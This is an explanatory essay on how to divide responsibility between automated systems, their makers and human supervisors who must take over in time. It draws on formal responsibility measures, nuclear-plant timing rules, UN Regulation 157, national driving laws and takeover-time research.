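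Grading responsibility by the chance of reacting in time avoids a sharp threshold. Under the last clear chance rule, the whole loss passed from one party to the other when the window shrank from 3.1 s to 2.9 s. With graded responsibility, the same change lowers the chance of success only from 0.68 to 0.63, which is about right for a difference of 0.2 s.

The distribution of response times has to come from situations as urgent as the one in question, because drivers respond sooner when they have less time. Using response times from drivers who had 7 s would therefore probably underestimate the chance of a driver who had 4 s reacting in time.

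The formula also accounts only for timing. If a driver has to guess which of two lanes is free, the chance of preventing harm is only half what the formula gives.

### A driver who ignores the request

Turning this chance into a degree of responsibility takes a further step. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define both a degree of responsibility and a degree of blame. They describe a situation by a set of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

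1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If no such changes would make it depend on the action, the degree is 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

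In the earlier example, two operators each left a valve open, and neither could have prevented the leak alone. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each operator a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change, closing the other valve, would have made that operator's choice decisive.

Degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Degree of blame allows for uncertainty by averaging over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting:

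degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Chockler and Halpern give the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

Neither formula includes a reaction time, but the second can take one into account. Suppose a driver hears the takeover request and decides to ignore it. The driver's degree of responsibility is 1 if they would have reacted quickly enough to avoid the lorry, and 0 if the car would have hit it anyway. The degree of blame is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, which equals the driver's chance of avoiding the lorry. It is 0.94 with a 5 s window, 0.85 with 4 s and 0.31 with 2 s.

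This result requires treating the reaction time as fixed. If the reaction time can vary in the model, even a driver who would have been too slow gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change (a faster reaction) would have made ignoring the request decisive. With a 2 s window, the degree of blame then rises from 0.31 to 0.65. Chockler and Halpern discuss a refinement that excludes unreasonable changes, and a reaction faster than the driver could manage seems a good candidate.

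If a driver responds at once but brakes too late, the degree of blame for choosing to respond is 0, even if the chance of success was 0.94, because responding did not cause the collision. The chance of success measures only how much a driver gives up by not trying.

### Dividing the avoidable risk

In the 11 to 0 election, Chockler and Halpern's degrees add up to 11/6 rather than 1, so a jury could not use them to divide a loss. Mu and Najib (2026) propose a measure that comes closer to what a jury does in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*.

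They start from PATL, a probabilistic relative of the strategic logics in the previous section. One can use it to say that a driver has a strategy that avoids a collision for the next 14 steps with probability at least 0.9, whatever the others do:

⟨driver⟩ P≥0.9 [□≤14 ¬collision]

If each step lasts half a second and only the reaction time is uncertain, this is true with a 5 s window and false with a 4 s one. Mu and Najib's extension, PATL-SR, adds an operator D for statements such as "agent i's degree of responsibility is at most 0.3". Checking these formulas takes at most polynomial memory.

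To define the degree, let v(A) be the lowest possible probability of the harm when the agents in group A do what they actually did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. If there are n agents, agent i's degree is

Dᵢ = sum over groups J without i of [|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(J with i) − v(J)]

where |J| is the number of agents in J. This is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result. It imagines the agents joining a group one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order. With two agents, the formula for the first is

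D₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

In Mu and Najib's example, two automated cars approach a junction in snow, and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. A collision is certain if neither brakes, and has probability 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. The first car's degree of responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first car's degree is higher because it was more likely to stop if it braked.

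The two degrees add up to 0.88. Nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is the risk that would have remained if both cars had braked. If both brake and still collide, both have degree 0.

In this example the chance of stopping depends on the ice, and a car that decides to brake does so immediately. Mu and Najib do not model reaction time, but P(T ≤ w) could replace their fixed probabilities. Suppose a driver ignores a takeover request in a car whose manufacturer left the automatic emergency brakes switched off. If switched on, the brakes would have stopped the car half the time, independently of the driver.

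| Response window | Driver's degree | Manufacturer's degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 4 s | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| 2 s | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

As the time available to react shrinks, the driver's degree of responsibility falls and the manufacturer's rises, because the driver is less likely to make up for the missing brakes. Under the last clear chance rule, the driver would have borne the whole loss with a 5 s window, despite the manufacturer's decision.

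The formula does not factor in who had a duty to do what. It would give the same figures whether the emergency brakes were required by law or an optional extra. A jury would have to consider that distinction separately.

### How much the human and the machine influence the outcome

Two further measures concern influence in general. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask what share of a system's behaviour comes from the human. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

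H(Z) = − sum over outcomes z of p(z) log₂ p(z)

Human responsibility for the outcome Z is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) ÷ H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after accounting for everything the automation measured, inferred and chose. For example, say an alarm in a plant sounds on half of all shifts. If the operator shuts the plant down exactly when the alarm sounds, the alarm determines the outcome and the operator's responsibility is 0. If the operator's decisions are unrelated to the alarm, responsibility is 1. If the operator follows the alarm nine times out of ten, whether or not it sounds, responsibility is 0.47.

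Douer and Meyer's main case is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They find that the human share of responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, so having a person "in the loop" may mean little. Their measure averages over many future events, so it is more useful to a designer comparing systems than to a court judging one accident.

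They warn in their abstract that the model ignores time. One version of the weapon system fires only if the operator authorises it, and the other fires unless the operator aborts. The model treats the two alike because the operator can get the same result in either. With a deadline, they differ greatly, because an operator who is too slow prevents an attack in the first version but allows it in the second.

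Strangely, with reaction times added to the formula, human responsibility rises as the driver's chance of braking in time falls. Suppose a driver gets a takeover request on half of all trips and never brakes without one, and let Z be whether the driver brakes in time. Human responsibility is then roughly 0.2 with a 5 s window, 0.3 with 4 s and 0.7 with 2 s. This happens because a driver who sometimes brakes too late makes the outcome harder to predict from the request, and the formula attributes all of that unpredictability to the human. The formula may still be useful for its original purpose, but it does not measure whether the driver could have prevented the harm.

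The other measure looks at what the machine leaves the human able to do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, count the safe moves open to one agent and calculate how many of them another agent has removed:

FeAR = (safe moves if the other had acted as expected − safe moves left) ÷ (safe moves if the other had acted as expected)

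A tiny constant prevents division by zero, and any score outside the range from −1 to 1 is clipped to the nearer limit. In one example, two agents occupy the same lane. If the first stays still, as expected, the second has six safe moves. If the first moves a step closer, the second has five safe moves and the score is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the first moves a step away, the second has seven safe moves and the score is about −0.17.

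*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count with the size of the range of safe accelerations. In the paper, a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path removes 30 per cent of this range and scores 0.3. The score does not depend on how the pedestrian then reacts. This makes it attractive for judging a handover, because a driver's mistake after the takeover request cannot reduce the responsibility assigned to the machine.

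The 2023 version assumes that everyone has perfect information and acts simultaneously, so it doesn't account for reaction time. In the later version, George and colleagues advise analysts to consider the limits of agents' abilities when choosing the settings, but their formula has no term for delay. Omitting the delay can reverse the verdict. Suppose a driver needs 3 s to respond and both neighbouring lanes are empty, so the driver can brake, swerve left or swerve right. The car is expected to give the takeover request 7 s before reaching the lorry.

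| Time from request to lorry | Safe options for a driver who needs 3 s | Score | Score if the driver could react instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | Brake, swerve left, swerve right | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 s | Swerve left, swerve right | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3.5 s | None | 1 | 0 |

An analyst who forgot the reaction time would conclude that a request 3.5 s before the lorry had not reduced the driver's chance of reacting in time. The analysis also has to begin when the request was due, because the 2025 version ignores the history before the starting point. Starting when the request sounded would therefore leave out the delay.

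Individual scores can also be zero when several agents cause the same delay. If a slow sensor and slow warning software would each have made the alert too late, correcting only one would restore none of the driver's options. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) deals with such cases by comparing what the whole group did with what was expected of it. The sensor and the software would then score 1 as a group.

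### One driver and the population

All the probabilities above come from a distribution over many responses, whereas a court usually wants to know about one driver. A chance of 0.94 could mean that every driver responds in time on 94 per cent of occasions, or that 94 per cent of drivers always respond in time and the other 6 per cent never do. Timing each driver once would produce the same curve in both cases, but in the second case a driver from the slow group had no chance of responding in time.

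The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that half of the variance in log response times comes from differences between drivers and half from variation within each driver. About one driver in seven would then have a personal median of 3.5 s or more. A driver with a median of 3.5 s has a 0.87 chance of reacting in time with a 5 s window, 0.66 with 4 s and 0.04 with 2 s. Using the population figure of 0.31 for the 2 s window would overstate this driver's ability to prevent the crash by a factor of about eight.

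One reply is to measure the individual driver's reaction time. This is difficult, because a driver who expects a test signal reacts faster than one who is surprised, and a defendant has a reason to react slowly. The car's record of the driver's earlier takeovers would be better evidence, if there are enough of them and they were as urgent as the one at issue.

Another reply is that the population figure is still the best estimate when a court knows nothing else about the driver. This is fair if the court treats the figure as evidence of the driver's ability and revises its estimate when it learns more. The objection matters much less to a manufacturer deciding how early to sound the takeover request, because the number of crashes across all drivers is the same whether 6 per cent of drivers always fail or every driver fails 6 per cent of the time.

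### Careful drivers who fail

A driver who had a 94 per cent chance of stopping, and didn't stop, was not necessarily careless. Six per cent of drivers who do their best in the same situation also fail, and investigators see only the cases that end in a crash.

Suppose that 10,000 drivers each get a request with a 5 s window. A hundred of them ignore it and the rest respond as well as they can. All 100 hit the lorry, and so do about 600 of the others, so only one crash in seven involves a driver who ignored the request. With a 2 s window it would be about one in seventy, and with a 7 s window nearly half. A longer window therefore makes carelessness a more likely explanation for a crash, but carelessness may still be less likely than not even when drivers who respond as well as they can have a very high chance of avoiding the lorry. The share of drivers who ignore requests is invented, and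 the result depends heavily on it.

The best reply is to look for evidence of what the driver did. Chockler and Halpern distinguish what an agent believed before acting from what people know afterwards, and note that legal theories have used both. Before the request, one could say only that the driver would probably stop in time. Afterwards, the car's records may show that the driver put down a book within a second, took the wheel after 3 s and braked after 5.2 s. That is good evidence that the driver was attentive but slightly too slow, and the original 0.94 adds nothing to the case against them.

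A low chance of reacting in time is not a complete excuse either. A driver who ignores a takeover request with a 2 s window gives up a nearly one-in-three chance of avoiding the collision. A driver who did so knowingly would deserve serious blame, even though the collision would probably have happened anyway.

### Supervisors who slow themselves down

If responsibility rises with the chance of reacting in time, a supervisor can apparently reduce their responsibility by becoming slower. Suppose a driver drinks until their median response time doubles to 5 s. If they have 5 s to brake, their chance of braking in time falls from 0.94 to 0.50. If they then ignore the takeover request, they would count as only about half as responsible as a sober driver who also ignored it, which is plainly wrong.

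One solution is to use the response time that the driver should have had. Chockler and Halpern treat knowledge in a similar way. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known of the danger and checked. The degree of blame is high if it is based on what the doctor would then have known. With the same approach to response times, the drunk driver who ignores the request gets the full 0.94.

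It doesn't deal with a drunk driver who responds at once and fails, since responding was still the right choice at that point. For this driver, we need to examine the earlier choice to drink. A sober driver who responded would have hit the lorry with probability 0.06, and the drunk one with probability 0.50, so drinking added 0.44. Mu and Najib's formula gives this result if the game starts before the first drink, because it compares what the driver did with the best they could have done from the start. A driver who drinks and then ignores the request has a degree of responsibility of 0.94, of which 0.44 comes from drinking and 0.50 from ignoring the request, so being drunk no longer lowers the degree.

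Starting earlier can make the blame for drinking too small when takeover requests are rare. If only one trip in a thousand involves a request, drinking before a trip adds less than one in two thousand to the chance of a crash. Chockler and Halpern's definition averages over everything that might have happened on the trip, so the blame would be tiny. The natural answer is to calculate the added risk assuming that a request comes. A Level 3 driver has to stay receptive because a request might come, so the rarity of requests is a poor excuse for being unable to respond.

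This reasoning applies only to slowness that the supervisor chose or could have avoided. An operator who becomes drowsy after an hour of watching a process that never fails has not chosen to be slow in the way the drunk driver has. Their chance of responding in time is just as low, but an employer could have raised it by arranging shorter shifts, and a manufacturer by giving earlier alerts. If Mu and Najib's model includes the employer and manufacturer as agents, it assigns them some of the avoidable risk.

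## The duty to give supervisors enough time

Many engineers and some lawyers place the first duty on whoever designs a system or authorises its use, because the designers could have made the alert come earlier and a supervisor in an emergency cannot. They hold that this party must give the person it relies on enough time to respond, and is responsible for the harm if it did not. On this view, a particular supervisor's speed matters only if the system allowed enough time.

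Designers have to meet this duty before they know who will be on shift or what will go wrong, so regulators often set a minimum time that every design must give supervisors to respond. This time is measured in tens of minutes for nuclear plants and in seconds for road vehicles. Aviation authorities also assume a response time for pilots when they approve an aircraft.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

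The Office for Nuclear Regulation oversees nuclear sites in Great Britain. Under its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a plant should stay safe without operator action for about 30 minutes after a fault requires a safety system. If a fault develops faster than that, the safety system should start automatically. It should also be able to work without operators for the whole period, for example by holding enough cooling water.

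ONR explains that the 30-minute figure rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need. An operator who can diagnose a fault in 10 minutes is free to act on it, but the designer is not allowed to rely on this.

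Operators may use the first 30 minutes to start a safety system by hand or to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing fault. The rule therefore guards against hasty actions that could harm the plant, as well as unreasonable demands on operators.

ONR sets out the calculation as a series of moments:

- T0: the fault creates a need for the safety system.
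- T1: the operator gets an indication of that need.
- Tp: the operator has detected the problem, diagnosed it and planned a response.
- T2: the earliest moment at which the safety case may count on manual action.
- Tc: the operator has completed the action.
- T3: the last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.

The interval from T0 to T1 is the alert latency, and T3 is the point of no return. The designer then applies three rules:

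T2 = the later of Tp and T1 + 30 minutes

Tc = T2 + time needed for the action

Tc must come before T3

Suppose the indication comes 1 minute after the need arises and the action takes 8 minutes. The table gives three examples, with times in minutes after T0.

| Time to diagnose and plan | Tp | T2 | Tc | T3 | Does the design pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 min | 13 | 31 | 39 | 45 | Yes |
| 12 min | 13 | 31 | 39 | 35 | No |
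| 40 min | 41 | 41 | 49 | 45 | No |

In the second case, the operator would be ready after 13 minutes and could finish after 21, well before it was too late. An accident investigator could find that this operator was able to prevent the accident, and a regulator could find, without contradicting the investigator, that the designer should not have relied on the operator to do so. A designer's failure to allow 30 minutes is therefore weak evidence that the operator could not have prevented the accident.

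Meeting a time requirement does not prove that an operator can do the task. ONR warns inspectors that time is never the only influence on an operator's performance and may not be the main one. An operator who has an hour could still fail because of poor displays, unclear procedures or weak training. ONR also asks for cautious time estimates that allow for the operator finishing an earlier task and sorting through alarms. It asks for a check on whether a small delay would make the outcome much worse.

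Regulators start the 30 minutes at different points. ONR counts from the indication to the operator, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event itself. If an alarm comes 5 minutes after the event, the operator has 30 minutes from the alarm under ONR's rule but only 25 under the association's.

### Where the 30 minutes do not apply

The rule covers the faults that a plant's design must withstand. For analyses of overall risk and of severe accidents, ONR accepts best estimates of how long operators will take, but it treats claims that they will act quickly in a severe accident with considerable caution. If an older plant cannot meet the rule, its owner must show why automation is not reasonably practicable and why the operators will have enough time.

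Work outside the control room usually takes longer, and International Atomic Energy Agency guidance suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum. Where the control room directs such work, ONR wants at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, followed by separate allowances for communication, travel and the action. If these last three steps took 2, 10 and 8 minutes, the designer could count on the result only after 50 minutes.

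Some simple tasks need much less time. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane, whatever the fault. The crane driver can act before working out what has gone wrong, just as the coach driver could brake without knowing which lane was free.

### Credit for operators in the United States

In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 governs when a safety analysis may "credit" an operator's action, meaning count on it to control a fault. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, sets times that a design must allow before an operator's action can be credited. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) now lists that edition as historical.

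The conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes how engineers used the 1984 edition of the standard. Early in the design of a plant, they applied simple time tests with cautious margins. They could leave a function to an operator if it passed, but otherwise had to automate it. Under the standard, engineers therefore decide who should act while they are designing the plant, before any operator could be blamed.

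The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered making its own time criterion compulsory. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, NRC staff identified the issue in 1978, when existing plants relied on operators to respond to certain faults. To estimate what automation would achieve, the staff assumed trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts during the stressful early phase of an emergency and once in 1,000 later. They assumed automatic controls fail about once in 10,000.

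In those figures, waiting makes an operator ten times more reliable, and automation makes the response ten times more reliable again, which fits ONR's reasoning well. But the figures were assumptions used to rank the issue. The staff put the total cost at $72 million and warned that their comparison of benefit and cost could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. It concluded that plants had dealt with the problem through better training, simulators, a review of each plant, and emergency procedures based on symptoms. These procedures let operators respond to readings, such as falling pressure, before they identify the fault.

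Reducing the time an operator needs is a reasonable alternative to lengthening the window, because the operator can then pass the basic test with the window unchanged. It probably works best for faults that operators have practised. In an unfamiliar emergency, the operator still has to work out what is happening, and the 30-minute rule reserves time for that.

### The transition demand on the road

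A road vehicle cannot give its driver 30 minutes to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, a type of Level 3 feature. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when making an emergency stop without the driver.

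The regulation calls for "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving but does not specify a number of seconds. It contains two other times, 4 s and 10 s, which are easy to mistake for the driver's deadline. The table applies them to the car in the earlier examples, which travels at a constant 30 m/s until it starts to brake.

| Time after the transition demand | What the car has to do | Distance covered |
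|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal and add a sound, a signal that the driver can feel, or both | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning, including a signal that the driver can feel | 120 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over | 300 m |
| 17.5 s at the earliest | Come to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 413 m |

A minimum risk manoeuvre is an automatic stop in the safest place the car can reach. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² and must switch on its hazard lights. An otherwise sound car must wait at least 10 s for the driver before starting the manoeuvre. A driver who responds after 12 s can still take over while the car is slowing down.

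If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once. The United Nations regulation allows for the possibility that the system cannot then meet its other requirements, so the driver is not guaranteed 10 s when help may matter most.

How early the demand must come depends on the reason for it. For a planned event, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must give the demand early enough that it can stop by itself before the exit if the driver never responds. At 30 m/s, this means at least 413 m, or about 14 s, ahead. The car must give the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a lorry, or a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

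Even if the system demands a takeover as soon as it detects a hazard, the human may not have enough time to respond. The regulation therefore requires the system to handle emergencies itself. An approved system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, and must brake or swerve when a collision is imminent. If a car with such a system hit the stationary lorry in the earlier examples, the first question would be why the car had not stopped by itself, even if the driver could also have braked in time.

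The car must also check that the driver can respond. Under the United Nations rules, it may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 s, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who suddenly fell asleep could therefore go unnoticed for 30 s and get the demand after 45 s. The automatic stop would then begin no earlier than 55 s after the driver fell asleep.

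When the car issues a transition demand, it must also turn off any film or game on its built-in displays, though it cannot stop the driver from looking at a book or a phone. If the driver then grips the wheel without steering, the system hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive. This prevents a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone from taking control by accident.

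### What a demand does to the driver's legal position

The regulation covers the approval of vehicles and leaves drivers' duties to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act has dealt with highly automated driving since 2017. The vehicle must be able to tell the driver to take over with a sufficient reserve of time, and the driver must then do so without undue delay. Like the regulation, the Act does not specify the reserve in seconds.

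In German law, "without undue delay" means without culpable hesitation. A driver who needs 6 s to take over because the traffic is confusing may therefore comply, while one who takes over after 5 s because they finished a text message first may not. This standard suits the facts of each case better than a deadline would, but a court has to decide afterwards how much time was sufficient and whether any delay was culpable.

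German drivers must also take over if obvious circumstances should make them realise that the system can no longer operate as intended, so the absence of a takeover demand is not a complete defence. The owner is strictly liable to people whom the vehicle injures, so a victim's compensation need not depend on whether the driver had 4 s or 8 s to take over. The time available matters more for the driver's own liability and for deciding whether the manufacturer should bear some of the cost.

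Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person sitting at the controls while an approved feature drives is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the way the vehicle drives. A transition demand starts a transition period, which must be long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then do so. The immunity lasts until the end of that period, whether or not the person has responded.

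The Act leaves the number of seconds to the rules for approving each feature. Motorists cannot rely on the immunity in late 2026, because the government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

The British approach makes the person's legal position easy to predict, but it depends heavily on those who set the period. If they approve 8 s for a feature and some careful drivers need 9 s, those drivers lose their immunity before they have a fair chance to take over, though they would still have ordinary defences to a particular charge. The Act therefore requires the vehicle to deal safely with a user who does not take over in time, which should prevent a crash in most of these cases.

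### Widen and Koopman's protected period

American law has no general equivalent. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman point out in Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) that a court can hold the operator of a Level 3 car responsible even while the automation is driving. A promise in the manufacturer's manual does not bind a prosecutor. They also note that no US jurisdiction had then adopted the UN regulation.

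*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), prepared for a congressional hearing, criticizes a company that was telling customers they would be able to play video games at the wheel but would not commit to taking responsibility for a crash that happened while they were playing. The driver might face civil and criminal consequences for using the car as advertised.

*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a state law that would sort driving into four modes and assign responsibility based on the mode in use instead of the SAE level.

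| Mode | Role of the human | Who has the main responsibility for avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A trained test driver watches an unfinished system | The manufacturer |
| Autonomous | Nobody has to watch or respond | The manufacturer |
| Supervisory | A person supports a system that steers for sustained periods | Moves between the manufacturer and the person |
| Conventional | A person drives, perhaps with some assistance | The driver |

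The supervisory mode combines most of SAE International's Levels 2 and 3. This avoids arguments over which level a feature belongs to, but the rules for transferring responsibility then have to work both for drivers who must keep watching and for drivers who may look away.

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes the main rule for takeover requests, a protected period within the transition during which the human cannot, as a matter of law, be negligent. A jury could not assign the driver any share of the fault for failing to act in that time. After the period ends, the ordinary test of negligence applies, and the driver is negligent if they fail to do what a reasonable driver would then do.

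Their proposal also treats the computer as a driver. If it drives less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances, it counts as negligent and the manufacturer is responsible. For example, if a car ran a red light and injured someone, running the light would be enough to establish negligence if a human driver would have been negligent to do the same. The injured person would not have to find the error in the car's software, as they might in a product defect claim.

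A second pair of rules applies when the car may not issue a takeover request. As Koopman (2023) summarises them in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, the car needs effective driver monitoring, and the person must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should. These rules matter most at Level 2, where the driver has to notice many hazards unaided. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman calls the supervisor's ability to intervene effectively the key to the safety of such systems.

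### Measuring the protected period against the right moment

Suppose the protected period lasts 10 s and the example car issues its request at various distances from the stationary lorry. The driver must brake at least 2 s before the car would reach the lorry.

| Time from request to lorry | Last moment to brake, after the request | When the driver could be negligent for the collision |
|---|---|---|
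| 7 s | 5 s | Never |
| 11 s | 9 s | Never |
| 15 s | 13 s | From 10 s to 13 s |

In the second row, the car reaches the lorry 11 s after the request, just after the 10 s protected period ends. But the driver's last chance to avoid the collision came at 9 s, within that period. A law that excluded liability only for accidents within the first 10 s would leave this driver liable for a collision that had become unavoidable before the driver's duty began. The protected period therefore has to be compared with the response window (9 s) rather than the time budget (11 s).

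A driver in that row who had taken control by 10 s but did not brake could still bear some responsibility for the extra injuries, because braking then would have cut the impact speed to about 21 m/s.

The first row shows how much the proposal changes. With a 5 s window, a jury in the earlier example might have put 60 per cent of the fault on a driver who carelessly failed to brake. With a 10 s protected period, the driver's share would be zero. The manufacturer would pay the whole $100,000 if an attentive human driver would have stopped, as one almost certainly would have for a stationary lorry in plain view.

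But if no attentive driver could have avoided the hazard, the computer was not negligent either. The protected period stops the loss from falling on the supervisor by default, but it does not automatically transfer it to the manufacturer. The victim might then have a claim only against whoever created the hazard.

### Too short for some drivers

A fixed period has to work for drivers who differ widely. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* cites takeover times from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. The upper end matches the result for the drivers with a 60 s countdown, so it is a poor guide to how much time people need. An experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, which the paper also cites, provides better evidence. With the same 5 s time budget, tired drivers braked harder, steered less appropriately and had a higher risk of crashing than alert drivers.

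Traffic also affects how well drivers take over. In the Delft study, 57 drivers each took over nine times with a fixed time budget of 7 s, then pulled out to pass a collision ahead. None of them crashed, but in heavier traffic they braked and steered more sharply, came closer to the obstacle and were less satisfied with their performance.

Widen and Koopman themselves raised a more serious version of this objection in Jurist. An automated car may put the driver in a situation no reasonable person could recover from, even with a 10 s grace period. A court should therefore not presume that the driver could have prevented the crash just because the grace period had ended. It would still have to ask what the driver could have done when they took control.

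### Too long for some emergencies

A car cannot always give its driver a long time to respond. To leave the driver 10 s at 30 m/s, it has to recognise the lorry 360 m away, which is impossible if the hazard is a load that falls 100 m ahead. A law that required 10 s before every handover would prohibit a takeover request in that case, even though an alert might enable a quick driver to swerve.

The objection applies much more strongly to rules for Level 2 systems, where the driver may be the only safeguard, than to rules like the UN regulation, under which the car deals with the emergency while the driver prepares to take over. With a Level 2 system, a fixed protected period could also excuse too much. A driver who looks up 2 s after the request, sees the lorry and does nothing for another 3 s would not be legally at fault, despite having a clear chance to stop.

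One could fix this by ending the protection early for a driver who actually knew of the danger and could act. The change would match the rule that a person must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should. But it would revive the argument over what the driver noticed and when, which the fixed period was supposed to avoid. It could also discourage drivers from looking up.

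More time does not always produce better takeovers. According to research cited in the Delft paper, drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. In one experiment with two-stage warnings, drivers preferred a 7 s interval, and with 9 s they paid more attention to what they had been doing before.

### Adaptive time budgets

The Delft researchers propose that the car calculate a new time budget for each takeover by adding a buffer to the time it expects that driver to need in that situation. Drivers in their experiment performed best when about 5 to 6 s of the budget remained after they regained control. They tended to rush or overreact when they completed the evasive manoeuvre within 1 s of taking over.

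The drivers also stated how much time they would have liked. From these answers, the researchers derived a simple rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s, if the prediction is 3 s or less

time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s, if the prediction is more than 3 s

The next table applies the rule to the lorry example. As before, the response window is the budget minus the 2 s needed for braking.

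| Predicted takeover time | Time budget | Response window |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 6.35 s |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 7.35 s |
| 3.1 s | 8.40 s | 6.40 s |
| 5.0 s | 10.30 s | 8.30 s |
| 7.0 s | 12.30 s | 10.30 s |

The buffer allows for large errors in the prediction. A driver predicted to take 2 s could take 6 s and still stop. With a fixed 7 s budget, a driver who needed 7 s could not stop in time.

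The rule has an odd feature at the boundary, where a driver expected to need 3.1 s gets almost a second less than one expected to need 3.0 s. Its authors also fitted a straight line to the same preferences:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

The line gives 8.7 s for a 3 s takeover and 10.4 s for a 5 s one, without the sudden drop. A manufacturer would do better to start from the line, since the drop would be hard to justify to a driver who crashed because of it.

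The evidence for adapting the budget is still limited. The rule's average error in predicting drivers' stated preferences was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7 s budget. But most drivers wanted more than 7 s, so a longer fixed budget might have predicted their preferences about as well. All participants performed the same lane change in a simulator, and none experienced a budget that adapted to them.

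The researchers limit the proposal to non-urgent situations, because the car has no spare time to give the supervisor when another vehicle suddenly cuts in. Adaptive budgets therefore answer the first objection to a fixed period much better than the second. They suit roadworks, motorway exits and bad weather, which a car can often detect well in advance.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum protected period and requiring the manufacturer to allow more time when the car predicts a slow takeover. The prediction would then be evidence of how much time the driver needed. If the car had predicted 7 s and the manufacturer had allowed only 5 s, the manufacturer could hardly claim that the driver had enough time.

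## How long drivers take to regain control

The rules for handovers assume that a driver can take over within a certain time, such as the 10 s before a car starts to stop itself or the 5 s response window in the lorry example. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments to test whether those times are long enough. On average, drivers braked or steered in less than 3 s, but in one experiment people took almost 20 s. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long a driver needs in an emergency, although a manufacturer could cite the first as proof that 5 s is ample and a driver's lawyer could cite the second in reply.

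### A typical experiment

The Delft study in which 57 drivers each took over nine times is fairly typical (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*). Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and sat in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. While the car drove itself, they did a memory task that involved watching a blue box change position. Between 30 and 60 s into each drive, the car beeped three times and showed a message on the windscreen. The driver had to take control at once, pass the collision 7 s ahead and then hand control back to the car.

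These conditions favour quick responses because the drivers had practised, knew that a request was coming within a minute or so, and had been told to respond immediately. A driver on a real motorway may have been reading for an hour before getting the first takeover request of the year.

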